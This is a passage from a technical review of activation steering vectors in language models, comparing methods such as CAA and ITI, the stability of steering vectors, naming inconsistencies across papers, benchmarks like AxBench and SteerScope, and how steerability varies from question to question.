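- **Prefilling** appends the matching or the non-matching answer to the question, as CAA normally does.
- **An instruction** before the question encourages the behaviour in the positive prompt and discourages it in the negative one. For corrigibility, the positive instruction asks the model to respond as someone willing to accept changes to its goals.
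- **Five-shot examples** are five answered questions placed before the real one, with answers that show the behaviour or its opposite.

Each of the three ingredients can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. Only seven are usable, because without any of the ingredients the positive and negative prompts would be identical. Prefilling the answer also changes where the activation is read. Braun and colleagues read it at the answer token when there was one, and otherwise at the last token of the prompt, where the model is about to answer.

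The test questions always had the same plain format. Braun and colleagues subtracted the logit of the other answer from the logit of the matching answer (a logit is an answer's score before the model converts scores into probabilities) and measured how much steering raised the difference. All seven prompt types raised it on average over the 36 datasets, and none was clearly best. All seven also lowered it for many individual inputs.

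Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, covers the same experiment at greater length. A dataset that was easy to steer with one prompt type was usually easy to steer with the others, and the correlation across datasets was above 0.8 for many pairs of prompt types. Braun acknowledges that the test format may favour the plain prefilled vectors, which came from prompts in that format.

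### Different directions, similar averages

The usual measure of whether two vectors point the same way is cosine similarity:

cos(u, w) = u·w / (‖u‖ ‖w‖)

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors with the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. For example, u = (3, 4, 0) and w = (3, 0, 4) both have length 5, and their dot product is 3×3 + 4×0 + 0×4 = 9, so their cosine similarity is 9/25 = 0.36, an angle of about 69 degrees. If the behaviour depends only on the first entry, the two vectors steer equally well despite the wide angle, because both move that entry by 3.

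The seven prompt types gave these similarities:

| Vectors compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| All pairs of prompt types | 0.07 to 0.86 |
| Both with a prefilled answer | 0.25 to 0.86 |
| Both without a prefilled answer | 0.32 to 0.44 |
| Prefilled, with an instruction, five examples or both | 0.61 to 0.86 |

The lowest values must come from comparing a prefilled prompt type with one that isn't prefilled. Braun and colleagues suggest that the model needs different representations to produce an answer than to produce the text after it, so the position where activations are read may explain much of the gap.

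Two vectors with a cosine of 0.07, an angle of 86 degrees, could still have similar effects. If each has a cosine of c with the direction that produces the effect, and their other components are orthogonal, their cosine with each other is c². In the example above, c is 0.6. For a cosine of 0.07, c is about 0.26, so each vector could have about a quarter of its length along that direction.

The averages don't isolate the effect of direction, though, because Braun and colleagues added the vectors at their raw length, mostly with a coefficient of 1. A longer vector could therefore make up for a less effective direction.

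### How many examples a stable vector needs

These cosines are meaningful only if the vectors change little from one sample of questions to another. Braun and colleagues found that with 5 to 30 pairs, vectors from the same prompt type varied so much between samples that the variation hid the differences between types. With 200 to 500 pairs, vectors from the same type had cosines above 0.99 with each other.

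A rough calculation explains this. Let μ be the average difference over unlimited pairs, and let σ² be the total variance of single differences around it. Averaging n pairs leaves a variance of σ²/n. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the leftover noise is almost at right angles to μ, so

cosine with μ ≈ 1 / √(1 + σ²/(n‖μ‖²))

The thesis contains what is needed to estimate the ratio. In the datasets that were easiest to steer, a single difference was about twice as long as the averaged vector, and in the hardest it was more than four times as long. These lengths correspond to σ²/‖μ‖² of about 3 and 15:

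| Pairs | Single differences 2 times as long | Single differences 4 times as long |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

This fits the thesis's measurements fairly well. With prefilled prompts, vectors built from 100 pairs had a cosine above 0.9 with a 500-pair reference vector on most datasets, and those built from 150 pairs had a cosine above 0.95. The smaller samples came from the same 500 pairs, which raises these figures a little. Vectors from two independent samples agree less well, because the cosine between them is the square of the value in the table. For two sets of ten pairs, squaring the value in the right-hand column gives only 0.40. At 250 pairs, sampling noise can account for very little of the spread between prompt types.

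Prompts with an instruction and no prefilled answer needed far fewer pairs. On most datasets, ten were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.95. This may not be an advantage, because it probably happens when every pair repeats the same instruction, and averaging can't remove the effects of that instruction's particular wording.

More pairs also seem to improve steering, up to the point where *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering* found diminishing returns. In the same experiments, a vector made from one pair of general descriptions worked poorly on the test questions. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports that vectors for a vegan persona steered better, and could be used at higher coefficients, when they were made from more examples.

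The higher tolerance may be partly due to vector length. Leftover noise makes a vector longer, and in the right-hand column of the table, five pairs give a vector about twice as long as μ. With that vector, a coefficient of 5 moves activations about as far as a coefficient of 10 would with a noise-free vector. But length can't explain the better steering, because coefficients from 1 to 10 were tested for each sample size.

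### Meaning or label

When Gao and colleagues changed which letter went with which answer, the vectors mostly kept pushing towards the old letters. But A, B and C stayed in the same rows, so a vector that seems to push towards C might instead push towards the third row.

To separate these possibilities, they also replaced the letters with X/Y/Z or 1/2/3 and shuffled the rows. Six assignments of meanings, three sets of symbols and six row orders make 108 versions of each question, and they tested every version with the same frozen vector.

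A vector meant to move the model from "taboo" to "expected" is built with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. In one test version, X means expected, Y means taboo and Z means normal, and the rows appear in the order Z, X, Y. If steering follows the meaning, X should become more likely relative to Y. If it follows the label's alphabetical position, Z should become more likely relative to X, because Z is the third label and X is the first. If it follows the row, Y should become more likely relative to Z, because Y is in the third row and Z is in the first.

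The table gives the average shift in log-probability for each of the three comparisons:

| Model | Meaning | Label | Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

Labels mattered more than rows in every model, and more than meanings in all but Qwen. In Mistral, the label effect was 4.68 with A/B/C, 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with 1/2/3, so much of what the vector captured was tied to the original letters. With an ITI-style method, labels also mattered more than meanings in the three models where Gao and colleagues could test it.

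The vectors picked up the labels from the part of the prompt that lists the options. When Gao and colleagues read the activations at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, the shift in answer probability towards the old label fell from 0.218 to 0.004. Rescaling the new vectors to the old length didn't restore the shift.

They also used gradients to find the directions, at most 16, that most affect the model's choice between answer labels. The part of the vector along these directions had only 15.4% of its squared length but kept 96.3% of the label effect. The rest kept 1.0%, so a test that measures only the label effect could miss changes to most of the vector.

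### The non-identifiability argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, turn this kind of slack into a general argument. A quantity is identifiable if the available observations could single it out. They argue that a model's outputs can't single out a steering vector:

1. For a small push, the change in the logits is roughly αJv. The Jacobian J is a table of how strongly each logit responds to each entry of the activation.
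2. Some directions v₀ don't affect the logits, so Jv₀ = 0. Together they form the null space of J.
3. Adding any multiple of such a direction to the vector therefore changes nothing: J(v + βv₀) = Jv.
4. Since β can be any number, infinitely many vectors with different directions produce the same outputs.
5. So the outputs can't show which of these vectors represents the concept.

If the output depends only on a vector's first entry, steering with (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4) has the same effect. Their difference, (0, −4, 4), lies in the null space, so adding it doesn't change the output. Testing on more prompts doesn't distinguish the two vectors if the same directions have no effect on any of them.

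Steps 3 and 4 are algebra, and the first premise is reasonable for weak steering. The second premise needs the most support. A language model has tens of thousands of logits and only a few thousand activation entries, so the dimensions alone don't guarantee a null space. The null space may also differ from prompt to prompt, in which case more prompts would narrow the choice of vector.

Venkatesh and Kurapath support the premise by measuring how activations vary over 200 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, they varied noticeably along only about 60 of 4,096 directions. But the model may respond strongly to a push in a direction where its activations rarely vary. They acknowledge that they didn't verify that the directions in which activations vary are the same as those to which the model responds. Also, if they recorded activations only once per prompt, 200 prompts could have revealed at most 199 directions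 of variation.

#### What the experiments support

Their experiments tested five traits (formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness) in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using the middle layer of each model. They built each vector from 50 contrast pairs and scored the steered text with ready-made classifiers. They compared two vectors using Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores divided by the standard deviation, and treated values below 0.2 as negligible.

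The main test added a random direction at right angles to v. The average d was about 0.12 in Llama and 0.13 in Qwen. Another test compared the mean difference with a principal component from the same pairs. The cosines between these two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet d never exceeded about 0.25.

The main test may have been too easy. As described, it added a direction of length one to v, which was an unnormalized mean difference. If v had length 8, for example, the combined vector would have a cosine of 0.99 with v, and the two would probably behave alike.

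The principal components give another reason for doubt, because for sentiment in Llama the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54) and still gave similar scores. This could be an extreme case of non-identifiability, but a simpler explanation is that neither vector changed the classifier's score much, which would also make the scores similar.

A further experiment used added directions of the same length as v and compared the logits themselves. In Llama, adding such a direction changed the logits 54 to 84% as much as steering with v had changed them, and in Qwen, 85 to 105% as much. A direction in the null space would have hardly changed them.

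Venkatesh and Kurapath point out that replacing v with a random vector of the same length changed the logits even more than adding the extra direction did. This is expected from geometry alone, because two vectors of length L at right angles are √2·L apart, whereas adding the extra direction moves v by only L. If all directions affected the logits equally, adding the direction would change them 1/√2, or 0.71, times as much as replacing v. The measured ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73 in Qwen. In Llama it was 0.47 to 0.68, so the added directions did have less effect than v in that model.

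These results fit Venkatesh and Kurapath's weaker claim that a random addition spreads its effect over many tokens and doesn't push the trait consistently in either direction. The outputs change, but the average trait score hardly does. But the average did shift in a test with new topics and genres, where d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to higher classifier variance, yet d divides by the standard deviation, so more variance would normally make d smaller.

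#### Equal averages, unequal effects

Similar averages also don't show that two vectors are equivalent in the argument's sense, which requires the same output on every prompt and at every strength. For example, one vector might shift four answers by 3, 1, 1 and −1, and another might shift the same answers by −1, 1, 1 and 3. Both average 1, but they shift the first and last answers in opposite directions.

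Something similar happened with the seven prompt types. The vectors' average effects on each dataset didn't distinguish them, but when the thesis compared effects question by question, the correlations were mixed, and those for the vectors from five-shot prompts were often negative. Other vectors that look equivalent on one test might also differ on new tasks or in open-ended answers, especially since only two models and five traits were tested.

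The argument also applies only to what can be learned from a model's outputs. A researcher who can steer a model can usually read its activations too, and may find that a concept regularly changes some entries and not others. Venkatesh and Kurapath suggest that extra requirements, such as sparsity, might single out one vector, but they didn't test any.

### Do the prompts matter?

Ye and colleagues found that the choice of prompts matters, despite the similar averages. Their best average success rate, 0.48, came from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour. When a finished answer followed the same prompt, the last token gave 0.25. In Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 0.34 and 0.06.

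Braun and colleagues made a similar comparison between instruction prompts with and without a prefilled answer, and found little difference on average. But they scored the choice between two answer tokens, while Ye and colleagues required readable text that showed the behaviour in answers to unrelated questions. Ye's finished answers were also full sentences, so the last token came well after the behaviour had appeared.

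Ye and colleagues think the best activations come from the moment just before the model produces the behaviour. To test this, they wrote prompts that stop at that point. One for dogs includes an instruction to mention dogs and some example answers, then breaks off at "During the week, I feel less stressed with my". Prompts of this kind gave the best results in all three models. Subtracting the activation for the unfinished sentence without the instruction and examples improved the vectors further, presumably because it removed what the sentence itself contributed.

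So prompts can matter a great deal. The evidence from Braun and colleagues is more useful than the null-space argument for judging whether any one vector *is* the concept. If several quite different vectors for corrigibility raise the same score by similar amounts, that score is no reason to call one of them the model's representation of corrigibility. This holds even if the vectors have different effects on individual questions, and even if the model has no null space.

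Vectors built from different example sets can resemble one another and still fail to change a model's behaviour. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) tested vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning reflect how it reached its answer. In Qwen3.5-9B, vectors from different example sets had cosine similarities of 0.30 to 0.64, far above what random directions would give, but steering with them had no effect on the behaviour.

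## The same method name in different papers and benchmarks

Researchers who reuse a published steering method usually change something, such as the example texts, the tokens they steer or the length of the vector, but keep the name if the central idea seems the same. Deciding when the name becomes misleading takes some judgment, but a workable test is to treat a difference as harmless if retuning the coefficient or collecting more pairs would remove it. Retuning can offset a change in the vector's length, but not the use of probe weights instead of a mean difference, because the two vectors point in different directions.

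### Five versions of CAA

Tan and colleagues followed the original CAA closely but added the vector only at the last token. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (Ali, Xu and colleagues, 2024) added the vector at every token, including those of the question. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li), which compared CAA with three other methods, left the vector at its raw length. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) used a single prompt for each concept.

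| Paper | Examples | Read position | Layer | Write position | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues (original) | 290 to 1,000 pairs | Answer letter | 13 in Llama 2 7B, after a search | Every token after the user's prompt | Common length across behaviours |
| Tan and colleagues | About 400 pairs for most datasets | Answer letter | 13 in Llama 2 7B, 21 in Qwen 1.5 14B | Last token | Raw length |
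| Ali and colleagues | Pairs, number not stated | Last token | Each layer in turn | Every token | Average length of the differences |
| Im and Li | Pairs, partly from the original datasets | Answer letter, or end of a written answer | 13 in Llama 2 7B | Generated tokens | Raw length |
| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | One prompt and 152 baseline words | Last token of the prompt | About two-thirds of the way through | Last token of the prompt | Raw length |

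The method in the last row differs most from the original. The prompt for London is "Tell me about London", and the baseline words are everyday nouns such as "Table" and "Lamp". It uses no contrast pairs, so it is closer to mean-centring than to CAA. Averaging over the 152 baseline words reduces the influence of their incidental features, but the positive side is a single prompt, so all of its incidental features stay in the vector.

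The description also doesn't specify whether the baseline words appeared in the same "Tell me about" sentence. If they didn't, every vector includes the same difference between a request and a bare word. This could affect the paper's main finding. Fonseca Rivera and Africa fine-tuned seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations, and the best model detected 95.5% of the vectors for concepts it hadn't seen in training. A shared component would make the vectors easier to detect, and vectors built from question-and-answer pairs wouldn't have it.

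The same experiment gives some idea of which changes to a formula matter. The researchers computed vectors in other ways, rescaled them to the same length, and tested whether a fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B still noticed them:

| Direction | Cosine with the paper's CAA vector | Detected |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of geometric medians | 0.94 | 96% |
| Logistic regression weights | 0.86 | 91% |
| Ridge regression weights | 0.70 | 64% |
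| First principal component | 0.29 | 1% |
| Linear discriminant | 0.24 | 9% |
| Random | 0.00 | 0% |

Replacing the mean with a median changed little, but for this model a principal component gave an unrelated vector. The cosines were computed on an unusual set of examples, so the logistic weights may be further from the mean difference on other examples. Two vectors that a model detects equally often could also differ in how they steer its answers.

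### ITI without its heads or its direction

The meaning of ITI has changed even more. In the original method, probes select 48 attention heads, and the default direction within each head is the mean difference. Two later papers keep only the probe. Im and Li train one classifier on the residual stream and steer with its weights. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the same under the name "probe-based steering" and credits it to the ITI paper.

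| Paper | Where it steers | Direction | Examples | Write position | Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (original) | 48 attention heads across the layers | Mean difference | TruthfulQA questions with true and false answers | Every new token | Standard deviation along the direction |
| Im and Li | Residual stream, layer 13 | Classifier weights | The same pairs as for CAA | Generated tokens | Standard deviation along the direction |
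| Gao, Zhang and colleagues | Residual stream, one of two layers per model | Classifier weights | 100 pairs per concept | All prompt tokens, in the main tests | Not stated |

Adjusting the coefficient could not undo these changes. They also put ITI at a disadvantage, since probe weights did worse than the mean difference in the original tests. A poor result for "ITI" in a later comparison may therefore come from the weaker variant.

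*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) classifies ITI as a method whose intervention comes from training. That description fits the probe version of ITI better than the original, which uses training only to choose which heads to steer.

### One method under two names

The opposite mistake, giving two names to the same vector, also occurs. Gao, Zhang and colleagues tested their theory on four kinds of steering vector. Their "DiffMean" is the average of the pair differences, and their "Mean-Centering" is the difference of the two averages. They built both from the same 100 complete pairs, so the two vectors are identical, apart from rounding. Mean-centring as Jorgensen and colleagues proposed it subtracts an average over general text.

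The paper presents agreement across construction methods as evidence that its theory is general. Two of its four methods are the same, so the evidence covers three. This weakens the evidence only slightly, but anyone counting the methods in a meta-analysis would count one twice.

Yang and colleagues also list DiffMean and CAA separately in their catalogue. They credit DiffMean to Marks and Tegmark, whereas Gao, Zhang and colleagues credit it to the CAA paper. Listing them separately is defensible if "CAA" means the whole procedure, with its lettered questions and steered answer tokens, and "DiffMean" means only the formula, but many papers don't make that distinction.

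### Which differences could change a result

By the test above, the scaling rule is harmless if the researcher searches a wide enough range of coefficients, and so is the choice between 400 and 1,000 pairs. Ali and colleagues add the vector just before the feed-forward network's output joins the residual stream, but in Llama 2 adding it just afterwards would give the same sum.

The write position is harmless in one kind of test only. In a two-option question, the model's next token is the answer, so steering the last token and steering every token after the prompt are nearly the same operation. In open-ended text they are very different. Gao, Zhang and colleagues looked for the coefficient at which most outputs became corrupted, using mean-difference vectors and answers of up to 32 tokens:

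| Write position | Gemma 2B | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 3 | 3 |
| All prompt tokens | 5 | 5 |
| All output tokens | 50 | 80 |
| Last prompt token | 50 | 80 |

A coefficient of 10 would ruin the text in the first two rows and have a mild effect in the others. The limits are rough because the researchers chose them by inspection, but they differ by a factor of 10 to 27, which is too large to ignore. Retuning could make the strengths similar, but the interventions still wouldn't be equivalent, since only some of them change how the model represents the question.

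Ali and colleagues show how such details can affect a conclusion. They measured how much CAA changed refusal in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and concluded that steering becomes less effective as models grow. Their fitted curve is

peak effect = 0.081 + 2.4 · e^(−0.42x)

where x is the number of parameters, apparently in billions. This gives about 0.21, 0.09 and 0.08 for the three models, so nearly all of the decline is between the two smaller ones. A curve with three adjustable constants can usually be made to pass through three points, so the good fit is no evidence for the formula.

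The researchers tried every layer but describe no search over coefficients. If activations in the larger models are longer relative to the steering vectors, those models got a weaker push, and the decline is little evidence of how steerable they are. The scaling rule seems to set the vector's length to the average length of single-pair differences. In Braun's thesis, those differences were two to more than four times as long as their mean vector, so a coefficient of 1 here might correspond to 2 to 4 in a paper that uses raw vectors.

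Papers also define steerability differently. Tan and colleagues define it as the slope of the logit difference between the two answers against the steering coefficient. Gao, Zhang and colleagues use the slope of the success rate in open-ended text, divided by the vector's length. Doubling the vector's length doubles the first measure, as long as the response is linear, and leaves the second unchanged.

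### Im and Li's comparison of four directions

Comparing methods within one experiment avoids many of these problems. Im and Li tested four methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, using seven behaviours such as corrigibility and refusal. They kept the contrast pairs, layer and read position the same and changed only the formula for the vector. The four formulas were the mean difference (which they call "CAA"), classifier weights ("ITI"), the first principal component of the pair differences ("RepE") and the first principal component of the activations themselves.

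For the two-option questions they chose a coefficient for each method on separate validation questions, from six values between 0.5 and 3. For open-ended answers, they used +1 and −1 for everything, and GPT-4 rated how well the text matched the behaviour. Averaged over the seven behaviours, their results are as follows:

| Test | Mean difference | Classifier | PCA of differences | PCA of activations |
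|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the target answer, steering towards it | 71.1% | 56.2% | 53.0% | 53.0% |
| Probability of the target answer, steering away | 22.6% | 33.1% | 41.5% | 44.8% |
| Open-ended rating at +1 minus rating at −1 | 1.09 | 1.65 | −0.05 | 0.24 |

The mean difference performed best on all seven behaviours in both two-option tests. Im and Li connect this to a theorem that the mean difference minimises the average squared distance between a steered negative activation and its positive partner. The theorem is correct, but it is the familiar fact that an average minimises squared error. It doesn't show that moving an activation close to its positive partner produces the intended text, which can only be tested by experiment.

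The open-ended result is closer than it appears from the paper's summary. The mean difference came first on four behaviours and the classifier on three, but the classifier has the higher average. That average depends heavily on corrigibility, where the classifier scored 7.58 and the mean difference 2.28. Without corrigibility, the mean difference averages 0.90 and the classifier 0.66.

#### How equal the conditions were

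Im and Li used the same range of coefficients for each method, but the vectors differed in length, so the same coefficient changed the activations by different amounts. The principal components had length one, the classifier's vector had the length of one standard deviation, and the mean difference kept its raw length. They observe that the classifier's vector pointed in a similar direction to the mean difference but was much shorter, which limited its effect. The largest coefficient, 3, may have been too small to make up for that. Im and Li also chose layer 13 because the mean difference worked best there, then used it for the other methods.

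The principal components may have had a different problem, which is that they captured the answer letter rather than the behaviour. If the positive answer is sometimes A and sometimes B, subtracting the average difference, as standard PCA does, removes the behaviour and leaves the letter as the main thing that varies. The letter may well be the main thing that varies in the activations themselves too, since they are taken from the letter's position. If both kinds of PCA found this same irrelevant direction, their scores should be similar, and when steering towards the behaviour they were within half a percentage point of each other on every behaviour. PCA might do better on pairs without answer letters. It also did badly in the open-ended test, where the pairs were written answers, but that may be because its vectors were short and the coefficient was fixed.

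Im and Li also looked separately at questions where the unsteered model already preferred the target answer. For all seven behaviours, the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer, by 7 to 53 percentage points, while the classifier raised it, by 1 to 12 points. So the ranking reverses when a model usually behaves well already and the goal is to make it more consistent. The reason could again be that the classifier's vector is shorter, since a smaller change is less likely to overshoot.

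### AxBench and SteerScope

AxBench, the 2025 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, asks a different question. Its 500 concepts come mostly from a list of features found inside Gemma models, and a steered model succeeds if it works the concept into an answer to an unrelated instruction. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for expressing the concept, for relevance to the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean

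overall = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. An answer with ratings of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, while a fluent and relevant answer that never mentions the concept scores 0.

Written prompts ranked first in AxBench, followed by fine-tuning. Among the simple vectors, the mean difference steered better than principal components or probe weights. One limitation is the reliability of the model that rated the outputs. Its ratings correlated at 0.58 with those of five people who each scored 30 outputs. The people's ratings correlated with each other at 0.57, so the modest figure for the model partly reflects how hard the outputs are to score.

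In October 2026, Yang and colleagues extended this design with SteerScope, a suite that covers 23 methods and measures side effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness, and the handling of harmful and harmless requests. They tested every method on two Gemma 2 models with the same concepts and prompts, and the methods that learn from examples used the same 72 contrast pairs per concept. Most methods that act at a single place did so at layer 20. For each method, they chose the strength with the best overall score across all concepts, usually from 14 values. They used the evaluation prompts themselves to make this choice, which they acknowledge could make the scores slightly optimistic.

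The table shows the improvement in the overall score over the unsteered model, for 50 concepts and English prompts, with the chosen strength in brackets:

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.84 | 1.03 |
| A-PSR | 0.95 (2) | 1.18 (2.5) |
| Mean difference | 0.22 (0.8) | 0.35 (1.2) |
| Probe weights | 0.09 (3) | 0.21 (5) |
| PCA of positive examples | 0.08 (0.8) | 0.10 (5) |
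| PCA of differences | 0.05 (0.8) | 0.11 (5) |
| Mean difference with shuffled labels | −0.01 (1) | 0.03 (1.4) |

A-PSR is a version of Heyman and Vandeputte's token-by-token method that acts at every layer, not a fixed steering vector. It was the only activation method to beat the written prompt on this score in both models.

The mean difference again came first among the simple directions, but the size of its lead is uncertain. On the larger model, the mean difference peaked well inside the range of strengths tested, but the probe and both kinds of PCA did best at the highest strength, 5, and might have improved further at 6 or 10. The comparison by Im and Li has the same weakness. In another test with only 24 examples per concept, the mean difference led again, but on the smaller model all four simple directions gained less than 0.03.

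The choice of layer may also have made the simple vectors perform worse. Yang and colleagues used layer 20 because three of the more elaborate methods had used it. That layer is 77% of the way through the 2B model and 48% of the way through the 9B model. Tan and colleagues found that CAA worked best at layer 14 of the same 2B model for many of their datasets. Their test was multiple-choice, so the best layer for AxBench-style concepts could be different, but nobody tested the mean difference at other layers on those concepts.

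#### What happens when side effects count

Yang and colleagues averaged eleven measures of side effects, where 0.10 means a loss of ten percentage points of each measure's range. At its chosen strength, A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with side-effect averages of 0.11 and 0.12. No activation method expressed the concept more strongly than the written prompt without also causing more side effects.

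No method beat the prompt on both counts at once, but a user who wants a stronger effect and accepts the damage may still prefer steering. The researchers drew a million random sets of weights for the eleven measures, and the result held for more than 99.8% of them on both models. When they favoured weights concentrated on a few measures, it still held for 89% of the sets on one model and 92% on the other.

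The choice of measure can also change how the simple vectors rank. Yang and colleagues calculated the percentage of each method's improvement that remained when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish. A high percentage is easy to misread when the original improvement was small. On the 9B model, the probe ranked first of all methods at 123%, compared with 95% for the written prompt, but the probe's improvement had only risen from 0.21 to 0.26, while the prompt's had fallen from 1.03 to 0.98.

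#### Do the rankings agree?

Each comparison found that the mean difference is usually the best of the simple directions. This is fairly good evidence because the result held across different models and tasks. Im and Li used multiple-choice questions about behaviours in Llama 2, while AxBench and SteerScope used written answers about concepts in Gemma 2. SteerScope adds less independent support than it seems to, because it reuses AxBench's data templates, scoring instructions and scoring model.

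The comparisons agree less on how the other methods rank. The classifier beat PCA on two-option questions and did about as well as the mean difference on open-ended text. In SteerScope, the probe clearly beat PCA on the 9B model but only matched it on the 2B model. None of these comparisons shows how the original ITI ranks, because the versions tested steer with probe weights in the residual stream.

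### Can results under one name be pooled?

The argument against pooling results is that papers using the same method name add the vector at different layers, token positions and strengths, and build it from different examples. Any of these choices can affect the result. If one paper finds that CAA changes a behaviour and another finds that it doesn't, the cause could be the model, the behaviour or any of these settings. An average of such results wouldn't describe the effect of any single procedure.

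Different test sets make the methods even harder to compare. By 2024, steering researchers were complaining that most methods are trained and tested on datasets made for them, where they do well, and seldom on datasets from earlier work. CAA was developed with multiple-choice questions that have lettered answers, ITI with TruthfulQA, and ActAdd with continuations by GPT-2. In a table of published scores, differences would reflect the test sets as much as the methods.

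The reply is that a method in machine learning is normally a core idea whose details users are expected to tune. A training algorithm keeps its name when the learning rate changes. Comparing all steering methods at the same coefficient would also be unfair to those with short vectors. Variety can be useful too, because if the mean difference beats probe weights in several set-ups, its lead probably doesn't depend on one lucky choice.

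This reply is right about the coefficient, as long as researchers tune it. Two of the comparisons above used coefficient ranges that may have been too narrow for some methods, and the scaling study describes no coefficient search. The reply is weaker for changes to the core idea. Using one prompt and a list of nouns removes the contrast pairs that gave CAA its name, and steering with probe weights replaces the direction that made ITI work.

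Claims about which method works better, such as the mean difference doing better than PCA, can draw on experiments with different settings, provided that each experiment treated the methods equally. This doesn't work for claims about the size of an effect, such as "CAA raises corrigibility by 26 points" or "steering fades in larger models", which hold only for the recipe tested until someone repeats them with another.

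The same 2024 critics called for common benchmarks with fixed test sets, evaluation on open-ended text and realistic tasks, and reports of how much steering damages a model's general performance. AxBench and SteerScope do much of this, and SteerScope's code is public, so researchers can test new methods under the same conditions as old ones. But anyone who uses SteerScope unchanged also adopts its choice of layer 20 and a maximum strength of 5, along with any disadvantage these settings create for the simple vectors.

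## How much steering varies between concepts and between inputs

Steering vectors made and applied the same way can work far better for some concepts than for others, and a single vector can have the intended effect on one question and the opposite effect on another. Most published results are averages over a test set, which hide these differences between questions.

### Propensity and steerability

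Tan and colleagues proposed two measures that later studies have borrowed. Both apply to questions with two options, one of which matches the target behaviour. A model's propensity on a question is the difference between the two logits:

m = logit(matching answer) − logit(other answer)

A positive m means the matching answer is the more likely of the two. If only these two options count, the probability of the matching answer is 1/(1 + e^(−m)), which is 50% at m = 0 and 88% at m = 2. The original CAA score was this probability, but Tan and colleagues preferred logits because they should respond more evenly to changes in the activations. Near the extremes, the probability changes little. For example, increasing m from 4 to 6 raises it only from 98.2% to 99.8%.

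To get the steerability, they measured propensity at seven coefficients, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5, and fitted a straight line. The slope of the line is the steerability. With these coefficients, the least-squares formula simplifies to

s = (1/7) Σ α·m(α)

where the sum runs over the seven coefficients and 7 is the sum of their squares. A researcher can calculate s for a single question or for the average propensity over a whole dataset.

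Here are two invented questions, one with a slope of +2 and the other with a slope of −1:

| Coefficient | Propensity, question 1 | Propensity, question 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | −4 | 2 | −1 |
| 0 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.25 |
| 1.5 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Slope | +2 | −1 | +0.5 |

Raising the coefficient from 0 to 1.5 corrects the answer to question 1 but makes the answer to question 2 wrong. The model therefore gives one matching answer out of two both before and after steering, even though the average propensity rises by 0.75. Judged only by its average slope of +0.5, the vector would seem to work moderately well.

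Question 2 is an anti-steerable input, which means its slope is negative. Any negative slope counts equally, whether it is −0.01 or −2.

### Slopes for individual questions

Tan and colleagues were the first to report how these slopes vary from question to question. They used 40 datasets, most from a collection in which a language model wrote about 1,000 questions for each trait. The traits included political and religious views, personality, and attitudes linked to AI risk, such as a desire for power. They built each vector with CAA from 40% of the questions, used 10% to choose the layer, and tested on the remaining half. The models were Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

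The slopes varied widely within every dataset. On questions about accepting a new goal that is neither more nor less dangerous, they clustered around a clearly positive value, but with considerable spread. On questions about myopic reward, they formed two clusters on either side of the median. In some datasets with two clusters, one cluster was negative. In several datasets, nearly half of the inputs were anti-steerable. Braun and colleagues later found that about a third of samples moved the wrong way in tests on the same Llama model.

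A vector with no systematic effect would also push about half of the answers the wrong way, so a figure near 50% means the vector gives almost no control over the direction of the change. Where the slopes form two separate clusters, the vector may still move most answers a good distance, some in the intended direction and others in the opposite one.

A badly chosen layer could have caused some of the failures, since Tan and colleagues used one layer per model for all 40 datasets. They checked this by repeating the layer search on the datasets that had responded worst, and the best layer was the same for almost all of them. The pattern also held when they changed the range of coefficients. But they tried only one kind of vector and added it only at the last token, so a concept they call unsteerable might respond to a different kind of vector or to one added at other tokens.

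### Steerability bias

Part of the variation comes from the answer labels, which are A and B and, in many of these datasets, also "Yes" and "No". Tan and colleagues balanced the labels in the examples, but the average slope still differed between labels. They call this difference steerability bias.

It differs from the familiar tendency of language models to prefer, say, the first option. Suppose that the propensity on a question follows a straight line:

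m(α) = b + sα

A model that tends to choose the letter A has a higher b whenever A is the matching answer. A constant correction to the scores can remove that preference, but not steerability bias, which is a difference in s that the correction leaves unchanged.

This bias alone could make half of a dataset anti-steerable. If every question had a slope of 1.5 when A is the matching answer and −0.5 when B is, the average slope on a balanced test set would again be 0.5, but the vector would fail on half of the questions. Swapping the two options would turn each success into a failure, even though the question itself stays the same.

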